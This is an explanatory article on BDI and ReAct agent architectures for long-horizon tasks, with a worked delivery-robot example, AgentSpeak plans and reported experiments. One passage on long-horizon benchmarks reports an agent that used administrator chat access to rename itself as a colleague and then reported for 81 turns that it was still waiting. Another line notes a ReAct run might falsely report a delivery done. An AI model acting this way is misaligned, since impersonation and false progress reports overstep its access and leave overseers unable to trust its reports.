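# Belief-Desire-Intention and ReAct agents: how they carry out long tasks, and how far they can be predicted and controlled

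## What an agent architecture is and why long tasks need one

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its architecture is the arrangement of its parts (perception, memory, planning, action) and the order in which they run. Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) agents store explicit statements of their beliefs, the outcomes they desire and the goals they have committed to, and they act by running ready-made plans from a library. ReAct agents, whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting", use a language model that writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Most agents built on language models follow some version of the ReAct design.

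BDI came out of philosophy and real-time control in the 1980s. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, a philosophical study of human action, treated intentions as elements of partial plans that shape a person's further reasoning. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, described the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a program that controlled Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI International. *Planning Agents*, a later paper on agent design, calls PRS the first BDI architecture to be implemented. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, specified a machine whose existing plans limit how much more reasoning it has to do. By the mid-1990s engineers were testing a BDI system for air-traffic management at Sydney airport, which Rao and Georgeff (1995) used as their main example in *BDI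 Agents*. ReAct came from work on how to prompt language models. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and by 2026 it was so common that *SkVM*, a paper on another subject, described large language model (LLM) agents in general with the words "An LLM agent works in a ReAct loop".

### Observations, actions and policies

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building must take a parcel from the mailroom to room 12 by 15:00. The building, including its doors and the people in it, is the robot's environment. Camera images and messages from the front desk are observations. Driving forward, opening a door and sending a reply are actions.

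A policy is a rule that leads from what the agent has observed to its next action. With o for an observation, a for an action and π for the policy, the rule at step t is

aₜ = π(o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

In many systems, including language models, π gives a probability for each possible action and the agent samples one, so two runs from the same start can differ.

The rule takes the whole history as input because the latest observation is rarely enough. The robot's camera shows the stretch of floor ahead but not the corridor around the corner. This is called partial observability, which means that the agent senses only part of the state of its environment at any moment. Rao and Georgeff encountered it in air-traffic control, where a few aircraft report the wind at scattered times and places, so no single reading gives the wind over the whole area. Under partial observability, two situations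 can produce the same sensor readings but require different actions. If the front desk announced ten minutes ago that a door is locked, the robot needs that announcement from its history because the camera can't show that the door is locked.

A history grows with every step, and a program that had to work through all of it each time would get slower and slower. Practical agents therefore keep an internal state, m, which stands in for the history, and update it as they go:

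(aₜ, mₜ₊₁) = f(mₜ, oₜ)

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, cite a definition by the computer scientist Pattie Maes that comes close to this formula. An architecture specifies a set of modules and how they interact, and together these must determine how the agent's actions and future internal state follow from sensor data and its current internal state. So an architecture is a way of building f out of parts. A thermostat hardly needs one, since the current temperature is enough to set the heating. The harder it is to choose the right action from the latest observation alone, the more the choice depends on what goes into m and on who or what may change it.

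### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a learned function from text to text, though many current models also accept images. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, write this function as y = LM(c), where c is the context, the material the model receives, and y is its output. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software turns the text into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns these back into text. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens that the input and output of one call can contain together.

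When a model writes "drive to the mailroom", the robot doesn't move until ordinary software reads the output, finds the request in it and carries it out. A tool call is a request in an agreed format that names an operation and supplies its inputs, such as a drive command with "mailroom" as the destination. The software around the model is called the harness. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the harness executes the tool call, appends the result to the earlier text and sends all of it back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user with no tool call in it, and then the harness hands control back to the user. This stopping rule doesn't check that the job is finished, so a designer who wants that check has to add it.

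*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) justifies each component by describing what would fail without it. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without an interface to tools, the model cannot observe or change its environment. The harness also has to manage the context, because each step adds observations and tool results to the same limited window, and a long run will eventually fill it. The harness can also limit what the agent does. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) includes permissions among the harness's functions. These determine which commands need a person's approval and which folders the agent may write to.

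In a language-model agent, the internal state m is largely text, and the harness strongly influences what that text contains. In the notation of *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the model draws its action from π(· | Cₜ), where Cₜ = CONTEXT(Hₜ) is the context the harness builds from the full history Hₜ. The full record of a run, called its trajectory, may be far longer than what the model reads at one time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores this record in a log outside the context window, and the harness can fetch earlier events from the log when needed.

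Writers disagree about whether an agent includes its harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" for the model and its prompting alone and treats the harness as separate, while Pan and colleagues count the harness as part of the agent. The wider usage suits questions of prediction and control better, because the model and harness act on the world together and an operator has to stop the combination. Measurements partly support it too, since changing the harness sometimes changes the score a great deal. Pan and colleagues ran a small OpenAI model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of long command-line tasks, under three versions of one harness. The model solved 36.0% of the tasks with the original program code, 57.3% when the researchers rewrote the harness's rules in plain English and supplied them as ordinary instructions, and 53.9% when a special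 runtime executed the same English rules. The original code had been optimised for a different model, which may explain much of the gap. On OSWorld, a test of using desktop software, the three versions of another harness scored within two points of one another.

### What makes a task long

Chen and colleagues measure a task's length by its horizon, the number of sequential decisions or actions between start and completion. They distinguish the horizon from two properties that people often confuse with it: the model's context window (how much text it can take in at once) and the system's memory (whether it retains information from one step or session to the next). An agent can complete a very long task with a short context window if the harness keeps summarising the work so far, though the summaries may omit something the agent later needs. Even a system with a very large window has no lasting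 memory if every session starts blank.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, do not accept a step count as the definition, and one run they examined shows why. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run contained 98 actions and lasted 22 minutes, yet only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, the renaming and the misdirected message, and those two decided the outcome. Failed attempts can also stretch a task that needs twenty operations to eighty, so a long run may be a sign of trouble more than of a demanding task.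 Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when success depends on holding on to information, on respecting the links between steps, or on recovering from trouble over many interactions. (Evaluators who want to know how demanding a task is often use another yardstick altogether, the time a skilled person would need for it.)

In a long-horizon task, later steps depend on earlier ones. If the delivery robot picks up the wrong parcel, it can do everything afterwards correctly and still fail. A hundred unrelated sums are a lot of work but not a long-horizon task, because a mistake in the third doesn't affect the fourth. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on business tasks in which later activities use the outputs of earlier ones and work on records that the earlier ones have changed.

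It may also not find out until somebody in room 12 reads the label. Feedback on long tasks often comes late, which makes it hard to tell which of many earlier actions caused the success or failure. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent has to pick out a living thing and then move it to an orange box in the kitchen. The value of the first choice depends on what the agent does several steps later. Partway through a run, a plan can therefore be going wrong even though each step appears to succeed.

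The world may change while an agent is deciding what to do. Rao and Georgeff listed this among the features of the domains BDI was meant for. In air traffic control, for example, the wind can shift while the system is calculating the best landing sequence, and again while the aircraft are flying it. Language-model agents mostly learn in environments that stay the same until they act. Schneider and colleagues call these environments synchronous, and call those that change regardless real-time. A folder of program code is close to synchronous. An office corridor is real-time, so the facts an agent relies on there can go out of date while it thinks.

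Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, measured how the time an agent spends reasoning affects its score in three simple video games. Each game advanced one step whenever the agent had generated a set number of tokens, so hardware speed did not affect the results. If the agent had no action ready, the game applied a default, such as carrying straight on. One agent reasoned at length and produced plans of several moves. Its average score, out of a possible 1, was 0.92 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per step but 0.05 when it allowed 4,000, because the positions it was planning for had changed by the time it finished. A second agent always answered within the step, whatever the game's speed, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones, where a greedy move leads into a trap a few steps later. A third design ran a slow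 planner alongside a quick reactor that could read the planner's unfinished reasoning. Its score fell only to 0.58 under the tightest token limit and to 0.50 on the hardest levels.

These are toy games, and the main results come from two DeepSeek models that are now old, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks or newer models. Performance also depends on training, not only on how the parts are arranged. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model on two similar games that paused while it reasoned, and it lost at least 97% of its reward under the fastest clock. The version they trained against a running clock, with new observations arriving while it reasoned, learned something about when to stop thinking. It lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on an unfamiliar one.

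### What the architecture has to settle

An architecture for long tasks must settle what the agent does next, what it remembers, and when it changes course. The last is the easiest to overlook because it rarely comes up in short tasks. Rao and Georgeff noticed that the two traditions they drew on handle it in opposite ways. In decision theory, an agent chooses again whenever the world changes, while a standard computer program, once started, runs to its end. They thought neither approach would work in a place like an airport, because the world may change again while the agent is choosing, and an agent that always runs to the end may complete a plan that is no longer useful.

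The robot delivering the parcel to room 12 faces this twice. At 14:40, during the delivery, a corridor closes. The robot may learn of the closure right away, through its sensors or a message, or only when it reaches the barrier. At 14:45 it receives a more urgent request, while the parcel is still due at 15:00.

Georgeff and Lansky imagined a similar situation for the robot Flakey in 1987. In their scenario, Flakey is an astronaut's assistant on a space station and is halfway through fetching a wrench when a warning light shows a fault in one of the station's jets. It stops, repairs the fault, goes back for the wrench and finally tells the astronaut. Unlike the wrench, the parcel has a deadline. The robot delivering it has fifteen minutes left, and must use some of that time to find out whether another route exists, how long the urgent job would take and whether it can do both in time. If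 it puts the parcel aside, something in its memory has to bring it back to the delivery.

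## How a BDI agent works

### Why the agent stores its intentions

The three main parts of a BDI agent's internal state are its beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent can revise its beliefs, and its desires may conflict with one another. The terms come from everyday psychology, but in a program they refer to ordinary data. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a set of short conference panel statements by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, describes a belief as anything that represents the state of the world, such as the value of a variable or an entry in a database.

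An agent needs both beliefs and desires. The delivery robot, for example, has to remember which doors are locked (its beliefs) and what it is trying to achieve (its desires). On the panel, Michael Georgeff compared this with a traveller who misses a train and can still find another way because she knows where she is and where she wants to go. An ordinary subroutine keeps no record of why it is running, so when it fails, it can't look for another way to reach the goal.

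The need for the third part, intention, is less obvious, since an agent could work out its best action from its beliefs and desires each time it had to act. Rao and Georgeff thought this would be too slow, and that running every plan to its end would be too rigid. They proposed that the agent calculate only occasionally and store the resulting decision as an intention, which it acts on until it has a reason to reconsider. They state that this assumes the agent can detect a potentially significant change more or less instantly. Otherwise, deciding whether to reconsider could take as long as reconsidering.

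The idea came from the philosophy of action. Bratman asked why people form plans at all and concluded that plans help them focus their reasoning. Bratman and colleagues give the example of a woman who has decided to attend a meeting at a certain hour. She now has to work out how to get there on time. She can ignore any option that would make her miss the meeting, and she can plan the rest of her day assuming she will be there. A mere desire to attend would not focus her reasoning in this way, because she may never act on it.

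To save thought in this way, plans should be consistent with each other and with what the agent believes. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can't also plan to pay cash for a book that afternoon, though she can plan to buy the book and decide later how to pay. Plans should also be fairly stable, because a plan that is always under review saves no effort. And they should be partial, since the details of a distant step are often not worth settling yet.

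Rao and Georgeff report that decision theorists and planning researchers doubted whether an agent needs all three of beliefs, desires and intentions, while some sociologists and researchers in distributed AI doubted whether these three were enough. Martha Pollack, one of Bratman's co-authors, claimed on the panel that forming intentions is one way, possibly among many, to keep an agent from getting lost in its options. She added that programmers can use BDI software without accepting Bratman's argument, because they can decide how strongly intentions should limit the agent's later reasoning.

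### The interpreter loop

Rao and Georgeff described a program, the interpreter, that repeats one cycle for as long as the agent runs. It works on stores of beliefs, desires and intentions and on a queue of events. An event is something the agent may have to respond to, such as a sensor reading, a request or a new subgoal. Each cycle calls these procedures in order:

1. `option-generator` reads the event queue and returns a list of options. If the front desk has asked for a delivery, the options might be to fetch the parcel now or to charge the battery first.
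2. `deliberate` selects some of these options.
3. `update-intentions` adds the selected options to the store of intentions, which commits the agent to them.
4. `execute` carries out one basic action, if an intention calls for one at this point.
5. `get-new-external-events` adds to the queue whatever has happened outside the agent during the cycle.
6. `drop-successful-attitudes` removes desires and intentions that the agent has fulfilled.
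7. `drop-impossible-attitudes` removes those that it can no longer fulfil.

Because `execute` carries out only one action, the agent takes in new events between actions instead of waiting for a whole plan to finish. `deliberate` considers only the options that events have raised, rather than everything the agent could do, and an existing intention stays in place until something removes it. Designers can set different conditions for removal, which Rao and Georgeff call commitment strategies.

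This form of the loop is idealised. It assumes that an agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no program can compute in general. It also does not specify how `option-generator` and `deliberate` could run fast enough for an airport.

### What made the loop practical

To get a usable program, Rao and Georgeff restricted what the stores can contain. They limited beliefs to simple facts about the present, such as "the robot is in the mailroom", without "either/or" or "if/then" statements. They put knowledge about how to achieve things in a plan library, a set of recipes that people write in advance. Each plan has a trigger, the event that calls for it; a precondition, which must be true before the agent can use the plan; and a body, which lists actions and subgoals.

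An intention became a stack of these plans. When a plan reaches a subgoal, the interpreter finds a plan for that subgoal and puts it on top of the stack. It finishes the top plan, removes it, and resumes the plan underneath. Most programming languages handle function calls the same way.

With these restrictions, the interpreter finds options mostly by lookup. It compares the event with the triggers in the library and checks the preconditions of the matching plans against its list of facts. In 1987, Georgeff and Lansky explained that they preferred this to building plans out of basic actions because planners that do so search a space that grows exponentially, and usually finish the search before they act. Much of the information an agent needs only becomes available while it is acting. A driver heading for the airport, for example, finds out which lane to take during the drive. A plan made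 up largely of subgoals leaves such choices open until the agent reaches them.

### Tracing the delivery

AgentSpeak(L) is a language for writing such plans, which the computer scientist Anand Rao introduced in 1996. Jason is a widely used platform that runs an extended version of it. A small plan library for the delivery robot could look like this:

```
@deliver  +!deliver(P, R) : at(mailroom)
             <- load(P); !reach(R); hand_over(P).

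@east     +!reach(R) : not closed(east)
             <- drive(east, R).

@west     +!reach(R) : closed(east) & not closed(west)
             <- drive(west, R).

@retry    -!reach(R) : true
             <- drive_back(junction); !reach(R).
```

Each plan starts with @ and the plan's name, followed by the trigger, a colon, the precondition (AgentSpeak's term is "context"), an arrow and the body. Capital letters are variables, so P can stand for any parcel and R for any room. The event `+!reach(R)` means that the agent has acquired the goal to reach R, and `!reach(R)` in a body sets that goal. The event `-!reach(R)` means that an attempt to reach R has failed. Rao included this notation in the original language but gave it no meaning. Bordini and Hübner, in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, explain how Jason uses it to handle failure.

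The table covers the robot's task from the front desk's request to the handover. It leaves out the idle cycles while the robot drives and the events from routine position updates.

| Cycle | What has happened | Beliefs | Intention stack, top plan first | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The desk requests `deliver(parcel, room12)` | `at(mailroom)` | deliver | Runs `load(parcel)` |
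| 2 | The parcel is on board | `at(mailroom)`, `holding(parcel)` | deliver | Reaches `!reach(room12)` and posts the event `+!reach(room12)` |
| 3 | The new subgoal is in the queue | `at(mailroom)`, `holding(parcel)` | east, deliver | Starts `drive(east, room12)` |
| 4 | 14:40: a message arrives that the east corridor has closed | `at(corridor)`, `holding(parcel)`, `closed(east)` | east, deliver | Stores the belief and finds no plan with a matching trigger |
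| 5 | The robot meets the barrier and the drive action fails | `at(corridor)`, `holding(parcel)`, `closed(east)` | deliver | Removes the east plan and posts `-!reach(room12)` |
| 6 | The failure event is in the queue | `at(corridor)`, `holding(parcel)`, `closed(east)` | retry, deliver | Runs `drive_back(junction)` |
| 7 | The robot is back at the junction | `at(junction)`, `holding(parcel)`, `closed(east)` | retry, deliver | Reaches `!reach(room12)` and posts `+!reach(room12)` again |
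| 8 | The subgoal is in the queue again | `at(junction)`, `holding(parcel)`, `closed(east)` | west, retry, deliver | Starts `drive(west, room12)` |
| 9 | The robot arrives, so the west and retry plans are complete | `at(room12)`, `holding(parcel)`, `closed(east)` | deliver | Runs `hand_over(parcel)`, which empties the stack |

In cycle 3, the triggers of both route plans match the event, but only the east plan's precondition holds. The robot hasn't checked that the east corridor is open, but its belief base doesn't contain `closed(east)`, and most BDI languages treat `not closed(east)` as true when that fact is missing. de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan call this negation as failure in their survey of the field, *BDI Agent Architectures*.

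In cycle 4, the robot keeps driving towards the barrier even though it has a stored belief that the corridor is closed, because the interpreter checks a plan's precondition only when it selects the plan. PRS, the system that controlled Flakey, had a similar default. Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, write that once PRS has chosen a means to a goal, it keeps to that means until it fails, even if changes in the world suggest a better one. They chose this default to limit the number of decisions the system has to make. A designer who wants the robot to turn round at 14:40 can add a plan with the trigger `+closed(east)` that uses Jason's built-in command to force the current attempt to fail.

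The last step of the retry plan is important because when a failure plan finishes, Jason continues as if the agent had achieved the original goal, as Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014) point out in their lecture slides, *Multiagent Systems*. If the retry plan ended after `drive_back(junction)`, the robot would go on to the next step of the deliver plan and try to hand over the parcel at an empty junction.

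Jason also differs from the abstract loop in how it handles a goal that has already been achieved. Suppose the person in room 12 meets the robot in the corridor and takes the parcel. Rao and Georgeff's interpreter would drop the goal once the agent believed it had been achieved. In Jason and PRS, according to de Silva and colleagues, a goal is a commitment to carry out a procedure, and a change of belief doesn't normally cancel it. A robot running Jason would therefore drive on to room 12 and try to hand over a parcel it no longer had. Other languages, such as GOAL and 2APL, treat a goal as a state of the world and drop it once the agent believes that state holds.

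The urgent request at 14:45 would start a second stack beside the first. Jason and JACK, a commercial platform, use simple schedulers that run one step of one intention per cycle, taking intentions either in rotation or in order of arrival. Rotation works badly for a robot, which can only go one way at a time, because one stack may send it towards room 12 and the other may send it away again. De Silva and colleagues describe several schedulers that check for such conflicts, some by simulating different orders of steps. The delivery robot's designer would have to add such a scheduler, or at least a priority rule.

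### When no plan applies

Suppose the library had no retry plan. When the robot met the barrier, its attempt to reach room 12 would fail and no plan would have a matching trigger. Earlier definitions of AgentSpeak discarded the entire intention whenever no plan applied. According to Jason's documentation, the current version looks further down the stack for a goal that has a failure plan. The only other goal here is `deliver(parcel, room12)`, which has none, so Jason discards the intention and prints a warning on the operator's console. The robot stays at the barrier, still with the belief `holding(parcel)` but with no intention involving the parcel. The front desk learns of the failure only if someone there is watching the console. Another plan, with the trigger `-!deliver(P, R)`, would send the desk a message when the delivery failed.

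The opposite problem arises if the robot has the retry plan and both corridors are closed. Neither route plan applies, so the goal fails. The retry plan sets the goal again, it fails again, and this repeats until a corridor opens or somebody intervenes. To prevent this loop, the designer needs to add a plan for when both corridors are closed.

Bordini and Hübner explain that Jason programmers specify that an agent should not try again by leaving out the failure plan. Someone reading the program later therefore can't tell whether the programmer meant the agent to give up or forgot to handle the failure.

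Some other BDI languages recover automatically. If one plan fails, the interpreter tries another plan for the same goal, and if there is none, it looks for an alternative plan for the goal above. Whether the robot finds the west plan depends on when the language checks preconditions. De Silva and colleagues note that JACK can check them when a goal first comes up and store the list of usable plans in case of failure. When the robot's goal first came up, the east corridor was still open, so the west plan's precondition was false and the plan would not be on the list. The languages CAN and RAE check again after the failure, when `closed(east)` is in the belief base, so they would find the west plan.

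### The logic behind the design

Rao and Georgeff also defined beliefs, desires and intentions precisely in terms of possible worlds. In their logic, a world is a tree in which each fork is a choice open to the agent and each path is a course of action with its results. If the agent is uncertain about its surroundings, there are several trees. For an aircraft approaching Sydney, there is one tree for each possible wind speed at the next point on its route, and the branches in each tree are the speeds and altitudes at which it could fly. These trees are its belief-accessible worlds. Removing every path that misses the desired landing time leaves the desire-accessible worlds. Keeping only the best remaining paths, judged by fuel use and similar criteria, leaves the intention-accessible worlds. The agent intends whatever is true in all the intention-accessible worlds.

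The logic requires intentions to be consistent, so an agent can't intend φ and also intend not-φ:

¬(INTEND(φ) ∧ INTEND(¬φ))

An agent's beliefs must be consistent with one another, and so must its desires. This is stricter than Rao and Georgeff's informal account, which allows desires to conflict. They describe twelve systems for linking beliefs, desires and intentions, and let the designer choose. In a system with "strong realism", an agent only desires what it believes to be an option. "Weak realism" only rules out desires for things the agent believes are bound not to happen. Rao and Georgeff also discuss a requirement that an agent should not intend something merely because it believes it will follow from what it already intends. For example, a robot that intends to drive to room 12, and believes that the trip will drain its battery, should not thereby intend to drain its battery.

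Implementations don't run this logic directly, because they would have to prove theorems before each action, and there is no upper limit on how long a proof can take. Rao and Georgeff therefore reserved theorem provers for work done in advance, such as checking an agent's design. They regard the plan stack as an efficient stand-in for the intention-accessible worlds, because the interpreter works out possible sequences of actions only as it needs them. But the stand-in doesn't guarantee the consistency that the logic requires. Jason, for example, lets a programmer store explicit negative facts, and according to its documentation, the user must prevent a belief base from containing both a fact and its negation.

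### PRS, dMARS and OASIS in use

PRS was built for situations in which a late reaction can be dangerous, and Ingrand and Georgeff calculated how long it can take to notice an event. Let p be the longest time that any basic action takes, n the largest number of events that can arrive per second, and t the longest time the interpreter needs to find the plans that apply to one event. In the worst case, an event arrives just as the longest action starts, and the interpreter also has to deal with all the other events that arrive during the delay. If the delay is Δ, there are at most nΔ of these, so

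Δ = p + nΔt, which gives Δ = p / (1 − nt), provided that nt < 1.

If actions take up to one second, five events arrive per second and each event takes a tenth of a second to process, the agent notices every event within two seconds. As nt, the event rate multiplied by the processing time per event, approaches 1, the delay grows without limit. The formula does not cover how long the agent takes to deal with an event after noticing it, which depends on the plans. Programmers can guarantee a response time by requiring every decision procedure to finish within a fixed time, or by adding a scheduling plan, with its own fixed time limit, that interrupts unfinished deliberation and starts dealing with the event.

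Ingrand and Georgeff tested PRS on faults in the thrusters that control the space shuttle's orientation. On a normal mission, at least four controllers monitored these thrusters. In a workstation test with three simulated faults, two PRS agents began to process every new fact and goal within a second of receiving it. The system could detect and recover from most possible faults, and NASA was testing it at the Johnson Space Center in 1990. PRS also had plans about its own reasoning, which it could use to choose among suitable plans or reorder its intentions. If none of these reasoning plans applied, PRS chose at random among the suitable plans, so the same beliefs and goals could lead to different actions.

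Its successor was dMARS, the distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System. Rao and Georgeff report that engineers used the two systems to manage telephone networks and business processes and to simulate air combat. In the combat simulator, plans replaced rules written in FORTRAN, and changing a pilot's tactics took less than a day instead of two months. This figure comes from the developers, covers one project, and measures how easily people could revise the program, not how well the pilots flew. The company AOS grew out of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, where Rao and Georgeff worked. Levick (2023) writes in *AOS drives AI innovation* that the company released JACK in 1997 and continued to work with Australian and British defence organisations.

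Australian Aviation's *Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow* (1991) reported that OASIS, the air-traffic system at Sydney, was meant to reduce delays and their cost. *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)* describes the prototype, which estimated landing times, looked for the landing order with the least total delay and suggested control actions to the air traffic controllers. The prototype then compared each aircraft's progress with the sequence and alerted the controllers to significant differences.

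OASIS had an agent for every arriving aircraft, and others that modelled the wind, worked out the landing order, checked trajectories and coordinated the rest. Up to seventy or eighty agents ran at once. The agent in charge of the landing order kept to its sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate. The aircraft agents' plan libraries were deliberately limited to the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so an agent never considered having its aircraft fly low at full speed, even if that might have met the landing time.

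In 1995 OASIS was in trials with live radar data, which showed that a BDI system of this size could run on real traffic. Rao and Georgeff give no figures for delays with and without OASIS, so their paper doesn't establish that it improved on the controllers' own sequences.

### Who writes the plans

People have to write a BDI agent's plans, and the basic design gives the agent no way to learn better ones. The moderators of the panel with Georgeff and colleagues raised this as a known criticism. *A BDI agent programming language with failure handling, declarative goals, and planning* makes the related argument that an agent often needs to look ahead at the effects of choosing one plan over another. The delivery robot, for example, loads the parcel and sets off without checking whether any route to room 12 is open, because its deliver plan has no step for that.

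Pollack replied that Bratman's theory concerns how intentions focus reasoning, so it doesn't have to explain learning, only be compatible with some account of it. She saw no evidence that it was incompatible. This defends the theory but doesn't help an engineer who needs an agent that learns. Milind Tambe, who worked on a rival architecture called Soar, showed that the main parts of a BDI agent have close counterparts in Soar, which already had a learning mechanism that stores the results of past problem-solving for reuse. He concluded that BDI researchers could borrow from this mechanism, but agreed that their systems appeared to have nothing like it yet.

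Having people write the plans also has advantages. Georgeff and Lansky observed that much practical knowledge already exists as procedures that people have learned or been taught, and their robot diagnosed simulated thruster faults by following procedures from the shuttle programme. Rao and Georgeff added that a library can grow gradually, because programmers can add a plan without editing the existing ones. The new plan may still change the agent's behaviour, however. If it applies in the same situation as an old one, in many languages the choice between them is arbitrary or depends on their order in the file, as de Silva and colleagues note. A programmer who adds a third route to room 12 has to check when the robot will choose it over the other two.

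Later researchers have tried to reduce how much people have to write. De Silva and colleagues describe agents that learn from experience when a plan is suitable. These agents adjust the plan's precondition but leave its body as a person wrote it. Other agents call a planning program during a run to build plans missing from the library. The program needs a description of what each basic action requires and changes, and in most systems a person has to write this too.

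## How a ReAct agent works

In a ReAct agent, a language model writes each step during the run instead of drawing on a plan library. The model can write some reasoning before it acts. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed this as a way to prompt an existing model without further training. Developers later trained models to work this way.

### Thoughts as actions

Before ReAct, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but it can't look anything up, so a made-up fact in an early step can carry through to the answer. In other work, language models chose actions without writing out any reasoning.

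An agent that only acts has a set of possible actions, A, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ is everything it has observed and done so far. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set:

Â = A ∪ L

L is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write. An action from L is a thought. It has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. It only extends the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

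Thoughts help when the right action is hard to work out from the context in one step. In a household game, one agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one. The game's reply was in its context, but the agent's next actions didn't take it into account. A thought such as "the pepper shaker isn't here, so I should check the cabinets" puts the conclusion into the context, where it can influence the next action. Thoughts can also split a goal into parts, keep track of progress or bring in everyday knowledge, such as where people keep desk lamps.

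Because L, the set of possible texts, is unlimited, an agent could hardly learn from scratch which texts make useful thoughts. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, a language model that could already write well.

A thought such as "I will take the west corridor" makes some next actions more likely, but the model can still write a different action. Although the thought can read like a BDI intention, no interpreter makes the agent follow it.

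### The prompt and the loop

The original prompts contained worked examples, written by people who solved a few tasks of the same kind and typed their thoughts between their actions. One example asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first thought splits the question into steps: search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. The search and a lookup of "eastern sector" lead to the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" shows that the name has two meanings, so the next search specifies the United States, and that article gives 1,800 to 7,000 feet. A final action, `finish`, submits the answer. A new question follows several such examples, and the model continues the pattern.

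The loop around the model is short:

```
context = instructions + worked examples + task
repeat until the step limit:
    output = LM(context)
    context = context + output
    if output is a thought:
        continue
    if output is finish(answer):
        return answer
    observation = execute(output)
    context = context + observation
```

The examples for question answering had a thought before every action. The examples for household tasks, which can take dozens of actions, had thoughts only at important points, and the model chose when to write one. Nothing in the loop checks whether a thought is true or whether the next action follows from it.

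### The delivery in a ReAct loop

Suppose the delivery robot's prompt includes a map showing both corridors, a list of its commands and the request to take the parcel to room 12 by 15:00. One possible run looks like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'm in the mailroom. I need to load the parcel and reach room 12 by 15:00. | `load(parcel)` | 14:36. The parcel is on board. |
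| 2 | The east corridor is the shorter route. | `drive(east, room12)` | 14:42. Stopped at a barrier. Message received at 14:40: the east corridor is closed. |
| 3 | I can't get through here. The map shows a west corridor, and I have 18 minutes. | `drive_back(junction)` | 14:44. At the junction. |
| 4 | (none) | `drive(west, room12)` | 14:50. At room 12. |
| 5 | I still have the parcel, so I can hand it over now. | `hand_over(parcel)` | 14:51. The recipient has the parcel. |
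| 6 | The delivery is complete. | `finish` | |

In step 2, the front desk's message arrives at 14:40, but the model doesn't receive it until 14:42 because the loop waits for the drive command to return. The BDI robot also drove on to the barrier, but it had already received the news and had no plan for responding to it. The ReAct robot's designer could have the harness interrupt a drive when a message arrives, or break the drive into short moves, which would require more calls to the model.

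The main attraction of the design is that the robot finds the other route in step 3 although nobody has written a retry plan. The disadvantage is that the loop doesn't guarantee this step. In another run, the model might send the same drive command again or report the parcel as delivered. If both corridors were closed, it might sensibly message the front desk, or it might drive back and forth until it reached the step limit.

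The urgent request would arrive at 14:45, during the drive west, and the model would read it at 14:50, along with the report that it had reached room 12. The agent has no intention stacks to keep the two jobs apart. Both exist only as text in the context, and the model has to work out from that text which one to do next.

### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with two simpler prompts made from the same examples. They removed the thoughts to get an acting-only prompt, and removed the actions and observations to get a reasoning-only prompt. All scores below come from PaLM-540B.

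| Test | ReAct | Acting only | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (exact answers, %) | 27.4 | 25.7 | 29.4 |
| FEVER (correct labels, %) | 60.9 | 58.9 | 56.3 |
| ALFWorld (success, best of six prompts, %) | 71 | 45 | – |
| WebShop (success, %) | 40.0 | 30.1 | – |

Answering a HotpotQA question requires facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. The agent could search for an article and read its first five sentences, look up a phrase in it, or finish. ReAct did slightly better than acting alone, but on HotpotQA it did worse than plain reasoning. Combining ReAct with plain reasoning worked best. Switching to a majority vote over 21 chains of thought when ReAct found no answer within seven steps raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1. Systems trained specially for the tests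 were still far ahead, at 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER.

To see why the methods failed on HotpotQA, the researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each. They attributed 47% of ReAct's failures to reasoning errors, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, and in 29% the answer was right but didn't match the official wording. None came from invented facts, which caused 56% of failures when the model used reasoning alone. So looking things up largely removed this kind of error, but the agent became more likely to get stuck. The researchers suspected that the repetition came from always choosing the most probable next token, but they didn't test this.

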